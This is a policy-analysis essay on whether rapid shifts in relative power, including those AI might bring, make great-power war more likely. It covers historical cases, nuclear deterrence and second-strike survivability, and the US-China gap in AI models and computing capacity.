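Great powers may behave differently from states in general, and there are few enough of them to examine case by case. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) examines every pair of great powers between 1860 and 1945 whose relative GDP changed by at least 20 per cent over roughly a decade, and in which the declining state's military planners regarded the rising one as their main enemy in a region. Lee chose the cases without regard to whether they led to war. Of the 12 cases, 10 ended in war.

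Lee's explanation depends on the kind of war the declining state was planning. An attrition strategy aims to wear down the enemy's main forces in a series of battles, and usually means a long war with heavy losses. A manoeuvre strategy aims to paralyse the enemy by getting behind its front line and cutting its command and communications, as Germany did to France in 1940. It offers the hope of a quick victory with few losses. A declining state planning this kind of war has more to lose by waiting, because a stronger enemy can fill the gaps the plan depends on. The strategy also relies on deception, so the rising state underestimates its opponent and offers too little in negotiations.

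| Declining state | Rising state | Period | Declining state's strategy | Who attacked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Germany | 1860–1870 | Manoeuvre | Declining state |
| Japan | Russia | 1880–1904 | Manoeuvre | Declining state |
| Germany | Russia | 1890–1914 | Manoeuvre | Declining state |
| Germany | Soviet Union | 1925–1941 | Manoeuvre | Declining state |
| Japan | United States | 1933–1941 | Manoeuvre | Declining state |
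| Austria-Hungary | Russia | 1890–1914 | Attrition | Declining state |
| France | Germany | 1880–1914 | Attrition | Rising state |
| Britain | Germany | 1890–1914 | Attrition | Rising state |
| France | Germany | 1929–1939 | Attrition | Rising state |
| Britain | Germany | 1925–1939 | Attrition | Rising state |
| Britain | United States | 1860–1914 | Attrition | No war |
| Russia | Germany | 1870–1890 | Attrition | No war |

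Under Lee's theory, a declining state attacks if it has a manoeuvre strategy but not if it has only an attrition strategy. All five declining states with a manoeuvre strategy attacked, but five of the seven shifts in which the declining state had only an attrition strategy also ended in war. The theory therefore accounted for 7 of the 12 outcomes. Under Copeland's theory, a declining state in a multipolar world attacks only if it is clearly superior. That theory accounted for four outcomes, and power transition theory for two.

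The ten war cases come from only four wars, with four cases from each world war. The rule about main enemies also leaves out shifts between states on good terms, so the rate of ten in twelve applies only to states that already feared each other. Lee excluded the Cold War because nuclear weapons might change the logic, but lists two shifts from it in a footnote: the American decline relative to the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1961, and the Soviet decline from 1970 to 1985. Neither led to a war between the two countries.

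It is also possible that strategy results from the decision to attack rather than causing it, since a government that has decided to attack will look for a plan that promises quick victory. Lee replies that Austria-Hungary attacked in 1914 without such a plan. This is a fair point, but one case can't settle the question.

The declining state struck first in six of the ten wars. Fogg found a similar split in wars between evenly matched states that mattered to each other. The state that wanted to change the existing order started about half of them. Such counts depend on judgement calls. Lee names Germany as the initiator against Britain in 1939 because Germany attacked first, while Fogg names Britain because it declared war. *Power Transition and Conflict Initiation* (Geller, 1992) found that, among the strongest states, the effect of the balance of power on who starts a conflict depends on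 differences in growth.

If Lee is right, a technology that let a declining state blind its rival's command networks would be especially dangerous, because it would give that state a plan for a quick victory. People expect military AI to make such attacks possible.

### Germany in 1914

In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told Germany's foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that it would be better to fight before then. This comes from the foreign secretary's later account, but it fits the military situation. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by more than a third by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the border sooner. Germany's war plan depended on beating France in about six weeks while Russia was still assembling its forces. The plan would therefore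 probably stop working once Russia finished rearming, in about 1917.

Copeland argues that Germany's leaders saw Russia rising and deliberately brought about a continental war while Germany was still stronger. Levy thinks they most wanted Austria-Hungary to crush Serbia in a local war, but accepted the risk of a larger one partly because they would rather fight Russia in 1914 than later.

The main objection to the view that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia's rise is that it had passed up a much better opportunity in 1905, when Japan had just defeated Russia and revolution had broken out there. A government bent on preventive war would have attacked then. Some of the evidence for this view is also shaky. The diary of Kurt Riezler, an adviser to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, describes the chancellor brooding over Russia's growth in July 1914, but some historians suspect that Riezler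 rewrote those pages after the war.

Henripin (2007), in *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, interprets the First World War as a German challenge to an international order led by Britain, which makes Germany the rising state. Both readings can be true, since in Lee's table Germany was declining relative to Russia but rising relative to Britain and France. Fear of Russia probably did make Germany's leaders more willing to take risks in July 1914, but it does not explain why Austria-Hungary and Serbia were in a crisis.

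### Japan in 1941

Japan's navy expected a much faster decline than Germany's army had. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the American fleet by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners reckoned that their navy would fall from about 70 per cent of the American navy's strength in late 1941 to only about 30 per cent by 1944. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. The navy had enough oil for roughly two years. Its chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without an operation that might also be fatal.

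Japan's 1941 attack on the United States is the clearest case of a great power attacking a stronger one because time was running out. It fits poorly with Copeland's theory, since Japan had no military superiority. Japan also helped cause the shift in power against it. Washington cut off the oil because of Japan's conquests, and Japan could have had it back by withdrawing from China and Indochina. Its leaders rejected this partly because they would still have depended on a country that could put the same pressure on them again.

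Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, consider large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". They treat Japan, like Germany, as a rising state that was still weaker than its opponents. Whether Japan was rising or declining depends on the period. Its economy had grown quickly for decades, but in the autumn of 1941 its leaders were looking at fuel stocks and warship tonnage, both of which were about to get worse.

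### Great powers that declined without fighting

The United States overtook Britain without a war between them. By the usual estimates, the two economies were about the same size around 1870, and by 1913 the American one was more than twice as large. Britain accepted American demands for arbitration over Venezuela's border in 1896, and in 1901 it agreed that the United States alone could build and control a canal across Central America. Britain then moved warships closer to home, as Germany was building a fleet nearby.

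Britain had good reasons to make concessions to the United States. It could not have defended Canada, and the United States had a small army and no designs on the British Isles. Britain also stood to lose less from the concessions than from what Germany seemed to threaten. Lee codes Britain's strategy against the United States as attrition, which fits, since a quick victory over so large a country was hardly conceivable.

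Schweller (1992) argues in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that authoritarian leaders of declining powers preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one against a rising challenger. Democracies instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is not an exception, because Iraq was never a challenger for leadership. The rule is imperfect, though, since authoritarian Russia stayed at peace with Germany from 1870 to 1890 while Germany was pulling ahead.

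The Soviet Union is a harder case for the argument that rapid decline leads to war. It was authoritarian and heavily armed, and its generals could see that it was well behind in computing and falling further back. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff, warned publicly that computer-guided conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, responded by retreating. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 soldiers, and the following year he let communist governments in eastern Europe fall. In 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Even the officials who tried to depose him in August 1991 had no plan to attack the West and were trying to hold the Soviet Union together.

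Scholars disagree about why the Soviet Union retreated from Eastern Europe. Some stress the burden of military spending on a stagnant economy, and others stress Gorbachev's convictions. Soviet nuclear forces also protected Russia itself from invasion, however far it retreated in Europe. All three probably mattered, so the case is poor evidence of what a great power would do without nuclear forces or under a different leader.

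Declining great powers retreat more often than the famous wars suggest. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of the largest economies. The declining state cut its commitments in at least 11 of them and perhaps as many as 15, and faster declines generally led to deeper cuts. Lee's study, which found ten wars in twelve cases, included only declining powers with a rising enemy, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A fast decline may therefore lead a state to retreat or to go to war, and which one depends a good deal on whether it trusts its rival enough to give ground.

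### The American atomic monopoly

The closest parallel to a sudden lead in AI is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own but could not strike back at American cities until then. In theory, this was an ideal moment for preventive war.

Some American officials raised the idea of attacking a rival to stop it from becoming a nuclear threat. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any attempt to make atomic weapons by a country that was not a firm ally. By spring 1950 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel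 cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union partly because its nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. It had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. It had also sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet forces stood in the middle of Europe. NSC-68 judged that an atomic attack would not by itself make Moscow surrender, that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such a war repugnant.

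Another reason is that Washington misjudged how much time it had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government that believes it has four more years has no reason to hurry, so a shrinking advantage does not cause war if leaders don't realize how soon they will lose it.

The United States and the Soviet Union also tried to bargain and failed. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it would give up its bombs only after inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither trusted the other to carry out its part later, which is the commitment problem, but the failure led to an arms race, not a war. The American nuclear monopoly also gave Washington little leverage, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin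 for almost a year before it had a bomb.

The Soviet experience after Hiroshima may matter more for AI than the American one. The bomb changed the balance of power overnight, but it gave Stalin no reason for preventive war because the shift had already happened, so he set up a crash programme to catch up. A trailing state is tempted to attack only if it can see a shift coming and still has time to stop it. Japan was in that position in 1941, and Germany thought it was in 1914. An AI breakthrough that took rivals by surprise would resemble 1945, while a long, public race towards a capability that everyone expected to be decisive would be more like 1914.

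The parallel between the bomb and AI is limited, and it rests on one case. Using a bomb requires an aircraft and a target and is unmistakably an act of war. A state could use an AI lead in ways that fall short of war, such as stealing secrets or running its economy better, so it might use that lead more readily than the United States used its bombs.

Among great powers, the record weakly supports the idea that faster shifts in power cause more war. Expectations of rapid decline clearly influenced Japan and probably Germany. But the Soviet Union's decline and the loss of the American nuclear monopoly were also fast, and neither led to war. The other factors listed in Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, especially the chance of winning now, seem to have mattered at least as much as the expected rate of decline.

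### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have been much readier to use force against weaker countries that were trying to build nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the years from 1941 to 2000 and found that governments were most likely to attack a country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if they had already fought that country, if it was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy was opposed to theirs.

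In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Prime minister Menachem Begin's government defended the raid as preventive. It said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs, and that Israel had to act before it started up because bombing it afterwards would have spread radioactive fallout over the city. The raid may have backfired, since Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007.

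In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military commanders. Prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within months. The United States then bombed three of the nuclear sites, and President Donald Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon, so the two governments acted on what Iran might soon be able to do. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a much larger war against Iran, attacking far more than its nuclear sites.

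Iraq, Syria and Iran were all far weaker than their attackers in the air, and none could strike back with nuclear weapons. That matches Schub's finding that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising one. Germany is the only great power whose nuclear programme has been attacked. The Allies sabotaged and bombed its heavy water supply in occupied Norway in 1943, when they were already at war with it.

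The closest any state came to attacking a great power's nuclear programme in peacetime was probably in the 1960s, when the United States and then the Soviet Union considered striking China's. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy had an envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about action against China's nuclear sites, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials kept studying air strikes and sabotage. Some State Department analysts argued that a few Chinese bombs would change little and that China could rebuild whatever the United States destroyed. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, during border fighting between China and the Soviet Union, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on the same sites, but the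 Soviet Union never carried one out.

China was poor in 1964, and many people would not have called it a great power, but both superpowers considered attacking it and decided that the gain was not worth the risk. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, regarded a war to stop an Iranian bomb as the more pressing danger and a preventive war between the United States and China as the more serious one. Since 1945, states have launched several attacks to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, but no great power has fought a preventive war against another.

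## Whether nuclear weapons break the link between shifting power and war

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason for this restraint between great powers. In the bargaining model, states have no reason to fight a preventive war if the damage would be great enough, and the damage from a nuclear war would outweigh almost anything a state could hope to protect. So anyone who thinks AI makes great-power war more likely must believe either that nuclear weapons deter war less than most people suppose or that AI will weaken their effect.

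### Why conquest stopped paying

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could retaliate after absorbing a first attack. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s that nuclear weapons change war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and that this matters more than the size of the explosions. An invader could win every battle against a state with a second-strike capability and still lose its own capital, so conquering that state is not worth it however strong the invader's army is.

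The number of warheads that would survive an attack therefore matters more than the number a state owns. A state with 300 warheads, 50 of which would survive, is safer than one with 3,000 on a few airfields that a rival could destroy in a morning. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* quotes Schelling's distinction between a world in which either side can obliterate the other by striking first and one in which both can, whoever strikes first. Only the second is stable, because in the first the side that attacks wins.

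Nuclear states protect their weapons in different ways. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and also has bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide. A submarine can carry more than a hundred warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine would gain very little.

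### From a wrestling match to an auction

Fearon (2025) argues that AI will not undo this, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from today's systems to superintelligence, so that his argument does not depend on how capable AI becomes.

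His test case is North Korea. It has a tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945 a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear forces make an invasion too dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not even managed to make North Korea stop building its own.

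North Korea is an imperfect test, though, because it avoided invasion from the armistice of 1953 to its first nuclear test in 2006, thanks to its alliance with China and artillery that could hit Seoul. Russia may be a better example. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment noted that the United States' economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Yet the United States has kept its forces out of Ukraine, largely for fear of nuclear escalation.

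Fearon compares a great-power war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose a strong state wants a province that it values at 30, its weaker neighbour values keeping the province at 100, and either would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The strong state will press on only while it thinks the risk of nuclear war is below about 3 per cent. The weak state will accept a risk of up to about 10 per cent, so it can win by letting the risk rise to 5 per cent.

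If AGI made the strong state's economy ten times as large, the state could buy many more tanks, but it would still value the province at 30 and would have more to lose. This is why Fearon thinks economic growth no longer makes a state better able to take a nuclear state's territory. A state could therefore reasonably worry less about falling behind in AI than Germany worried about Russia in 1914.

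The auction does not make other forces irrelevant. Fearon claims only that the balance of interests matters at least as much as the conventional balance. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that the side with the larger nuclear arsenal got its way more often in crises between nuclear states, which suggests that resolve is not all that counts.

The argument has a larger gap where no nuclear state clearly owns the territory. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and the United States would have to risk its own cities to defend it. Neither side can be sure how much risk the other would accept for the island, so both might keep escalating. Nuclear weapons protect a great power's homeland much better than they protect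 its friends, so a shift in conventional strength can still matter a great deal over Taiwan.

### How much of the long peace the bomb explains

Both the timing of wars and the behaviour of leaders in crises fit the view that nuclear weapons discourage great-power war. The Korean War is the only war since 1945 that might count as one between great powers, and China had no nuclear weapons then. In October 1962 the United States had about 17 strategic warheads for every Soviet one, by the later count of its defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The American military chiefs wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but President Kennedy chose a blockade and a deal, partly because a few surviving missiles could have destroyed American cities.

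But the war that ended in 1945 also left two dominant powers, a network of American alliances and fresh memories of its horrors. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that those memories would have kept the peace even without the bomb. Memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second, which counts against his argument, but with only one nuclear age to study, we cannot test what would have happened without the bomb.

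Fearon's earlier paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, gives another reason for doubt. It uses Levy's data to count great-power wars in Europe, and finds 20 between 1648 and 1789, or 0.14 a year, but only four between 1815 and 1913, or 0.04 a year. Great-power war had thus become much rarer long before Hiroshima. The chance of no great-power war in the 73 years since Korea would be about 1 in 30,000 at the earlier rate but about 1 in 20 at the later one, so nuclear weapons may account for less of the peace than it seems.

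Fearon attributes the fall to war becoming a bigger gamble for rulers. In the eighteenth century, armies spent years besieging fortresses and the loser usually gave up a little land. After Napoleon, mass armies moving on better roads, and later on railways, could reach an enemy's capital within weeks and depose its government. Rulers also had to justify their wars to a public that no longer believed in the divine right of kings.

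Fearon illustrates how riskier wars leave more room for a deal, using a cautious state whose satisfaction is the square root of its share of the region's territory. An even chance of total victory or total defeat is worth as much to this state as a guaranteed 25 per cent of the territory. If stalemate is a third, equally likely outcome, war is worth a guaranteed 32 per cent. Two such states would both prefer any division between 25 and 75 per cent to a war that can't end in stalemate, but only divisions between 32 and 68 per cent to a war that can.

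On this view, nuclear weapons pushed an existing trend to an extreme. The two world wars are hard to reconcile with it, since both came after war had become so risky. They suggest that the nineteenth-century restraint could fail, and that something stronger has restrained states since.

Nuclear weapons have not stopped nuclear states from fighting each other. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested bombs, Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them out in about two months of fighting that killed roughly a thousand or more soldiers, but did not let its aircraft cross the line. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other's territory with missiles and drones for four days. In both cases the fighting stayed limited, as it did when Chinese and Soviet troops clashed in 1969.

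Statistical studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Robert Rauchhaus reported in 2009 that the odds of war fall steeply when both states in a pair have nuclear weapons. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller replied in 2015 that, with better methods, such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Few pairs of states have both been nuclear, so the result depends heavily on how researchers treat a handful of cases. Nuclear weapons probably explain a good part of the long peace, mostly by making leaders stop escalating early, but the evidence does not rule out a war that leaders fail to stop.

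### Three ways to lose a second strike

Nuclear weapons protect a state against any shift in power except one that lets its rival disarm it. Such a shift would be about as large and fast as any in the bargaining model. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways a rival could do this: destroying all of the state's weapons at once, cutting the communications its leaders would use to order retaliation, or shooting down whatever it launched.

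The worry that technology could weaken nuclear deterrence predates the current AI boom. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons were making hardened silos easier to destroy and that better sensors were making nuclear forces harder to hide. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. They also thought submarines were not inherently safe, because the United States had trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea for periods of the Cold War.

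Despite these dramatic numbers, destroying an entire arsenal would be hard. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, two silos would survive on average, and the attack would destroy all 200 only about 13 per cent of the time. Four warheads per silo would raise that to 98 per cent but would require 800 warheads. These estimates assume that warheads fail independently, but a single fault, such as a bad fuse design, could spoil many at once. Silos are also easier to hit than weapons that move.

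AI could help an attacker find mobile missile launchers and submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software that recognised launchers would shrink the area an attacker had to hit. At sea, AI could combine faint traces of submarines from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider such breakthroughs, along with an effective missile shield, as routes to a "strategic monopoly" that would leave rivals at one state's mercy.

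*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that AI could undermine deterrence. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been unaffordable rather than impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defence is hopeless. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would make it affordable to build satellites that spot submarines, underwater drones that follow them and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

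The tenfold figure is doubtful. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from factories and parts. Pimpale answers that parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them, which may be true of some parts.

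The rival would also respond, for example by adding ten $10,000 decoys to every missile. If the defender could not tell decoys from warheads, it would need 11 interceptors, costing $1.1 million, to stop a missile and decoys that together cost $1.1 million. Most interceptors in orbit are also too far away to hit a given missile at any moment, so the defender's actual cost would be many times higher. Winter-Levy mentioned an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

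### What an attacker could not know

Submarines are the hardest part of the problem, and specialists who have studied them are mostly unconvinced that AI will expose them. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only the combination of AI and passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades, which conflicts directly with Pimpale's hopes for satellites. Stefanick (2025) adds that a state can use the same sensors to guard its own submarines, and expects protection to improve faster than the threat.

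Forecasts that span decades assume a rate of scientific progress. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Submarine fleets change slowly. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century (*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, 2025). The tenfold speed-up is only a supposition, but progress would have to accelerate in some such way for the specialists to be wrong.

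Fearon's case against a disarming strike holds however good any one sensor becomes. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and silos at almost the same moment. That would take thousands of steps that nobody has ever carried out together and that the attacker could not rehearse against the real target. An AI system could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on guesses about secret forces, and nobody could check its estimate of success. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, went further in a 2023 book, arguing that no possible computer could fuse so much incomplete sensor data. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far, but Fearon's case does not rely on that claim. Even if an AI system reported that it had located every Chinese warhead, a president who ordered a strike would still be risking American cities.

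The defender can also cheaply add to the uncertainty by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones at night under cloud. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence, however great, can predict it before the order goes out. Fearon mentions a suggestion that states could put their missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal, if they worried that submarines were becoming easy to detect in the oceans. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's territory or send them by sea. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles.

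AI probably creates the most doubt about command systems. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy, and a state can keep its most important systems off any outside network. But these systems also contain software, and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. An attacker that delayed its rival's orders by an hour would gain time to hunt the rival's launchers, but it would still have to worry about arrangements that work without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, with instructions for the commander if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate after its leaders were dead.

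How much of an enemy's arsenal a first strike must destroy depends as much on politics as on engineering. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is useless, since the rest could wreck the attacker. But American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 as worth paying for. The ability to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal might therefore tempt a leader who believed that war was coming anyway, but probably not one who expected peace to last.

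Timing could matter more than any of these technical limits. Rivals would notice a state filling the oceans with sensors and would have years to respond, but a state that got much better at analysing data it already collected might gain an advantage unnoticed. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, but Washington never came close to trusting that advantage enough to attack. On present evidence, a disarming strike that a leader would trust looks very unlikely against Russia or the United States. It is less unlikely against a state with a small arsenal, and Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen.

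### When fear of losing the deterrent is enough

A state acts on what it believes about its deterrent, whether or not the belief is true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, thinks leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare Fearon's confidence with the fears of those who expect vulnerability. They point out that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

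Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of damage if it were struck first, and 80 if it struck first, because the enemy's surviving missiles would hit back. If it waits, its expected damage is 100 times the chance that the enemy attacks, so striking first is better only if it thinks that chance is above 80 per cent. If its leaders come to believe that AI targeting would cut the damage from striking first to 30, they need only think the chance is above 30 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and regards this kind of mutual fear as the more likely danger.

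Most of the time, fear would lead to an arms build-up instead. Russia developed Poseidon partly because it worried about American missile defences after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although those defences could not have stopped a Russian attack. Building more missiles is expensive and worsens relations, but it doesn't by itself start wars. Preparing to react faster is more dangerous. A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may plan to launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack, before anything has landed. It may also let junior commanders launch without orders, or let a machine decide whether to launch.

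In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. A rule that required immediate launch would have left little room for that judgement. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the case for automating nuclear retaliation. Fast new weapons leave leaders less time to respond, so an automatic reply might deter an attack that would otherwise look likely to succeed. AI might also make warning systems more accurate. The argument is logical, but very few scholars accept it, because one false alarm could be fatal.

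Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states to take fewer such risks when they are more confident that they can retaliate. States can restore that confidence safely with more submarines, better decoys and separate communication lines, but a submarine takes a decade to build. A government can adopt launch on warning by changing its orders and procedures, so the faster AI seems to be moving, the more attractive launch on warning becomes, despite its dangers.

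## How much AI is changing relative capability, and how fast

How fast AI seems to be moving affects how much states fear each other, but the argument's first premise is that AI actually shifts power between them by a large amount, and fast. To gain power from a better model, a state also needs enough computing capacity to run many copies of it, firms and officials who use it, and work that gets done faster or better as a result. Its armed forces then have to turn those gains into weapons and reorganise to use them. The delay ranges from months for a new model to decades for a whole economy, and a state that leads at one step may trail at another.

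### The lead in models

The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI. Most of the best American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the company that made them. The best Chinese models are often open-weight, meaning anyone with enough computers can download and run them. Comparing closed models with open-weight ones therefore gives a rough comparison of the two countries.

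Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier. By December the best American model scored 368.

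This lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind when they came out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

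The lag is longer for hacking, the skill with the most direct military use. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had found an earlier version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured for previous open-weight models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

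Others put the overall lead higher. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, estimates it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Part of the disagreement may come from unreleased models, which Raschka's method leaves out because it counts only models the public can use. If American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than the public one.

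A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leading model is. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index, and the best closed model scored 58. But progress is uneven, and AISI reported that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. A six-month delay matters little when progress is slow but a great deal just after a jump like that.

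### Catching up by copying

Chinese companies have stayed close partly by using American technology. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three sources: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside it, and distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation shortens the follower's work because the leader has already run the expensive experiments. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved against all three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

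How much distillation matters is in dispute. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro was a clear improvement even though Moonshot released it after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against copying. Moonshot attributes its progress to its own changes in how the model works, but it has an obvious interest in saying so, and it could have collected American outputs before the defences went up. If the gap stays at three or four months through 2027 despite the new restrictions, She Zongming's case will be much stronger.

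Copying limits how long a lead lasts, but it doesn't close the gap, because a company that learns only from a rival's released models will always be at least a little behind. It also works only on models the leader releases, so if American companies stopped releasing their best models, rivals couldn't distil them.

### The lead in computing capacity

If two states have the same model, the one that can run seven times as many copies has an advantage. Here, in computing capacity, the American lead is much larger. About 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of this capacity at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*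 (2025) gave the United States about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent, but it covered only a sample of 500 large systems, so the lower Chinese share in later figures is not evidence of a decline.

American export controls explain much of the difference. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. If Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips, Epoch AI expects its output as a share of Nvidia's to fall from under 4 per cent in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028.

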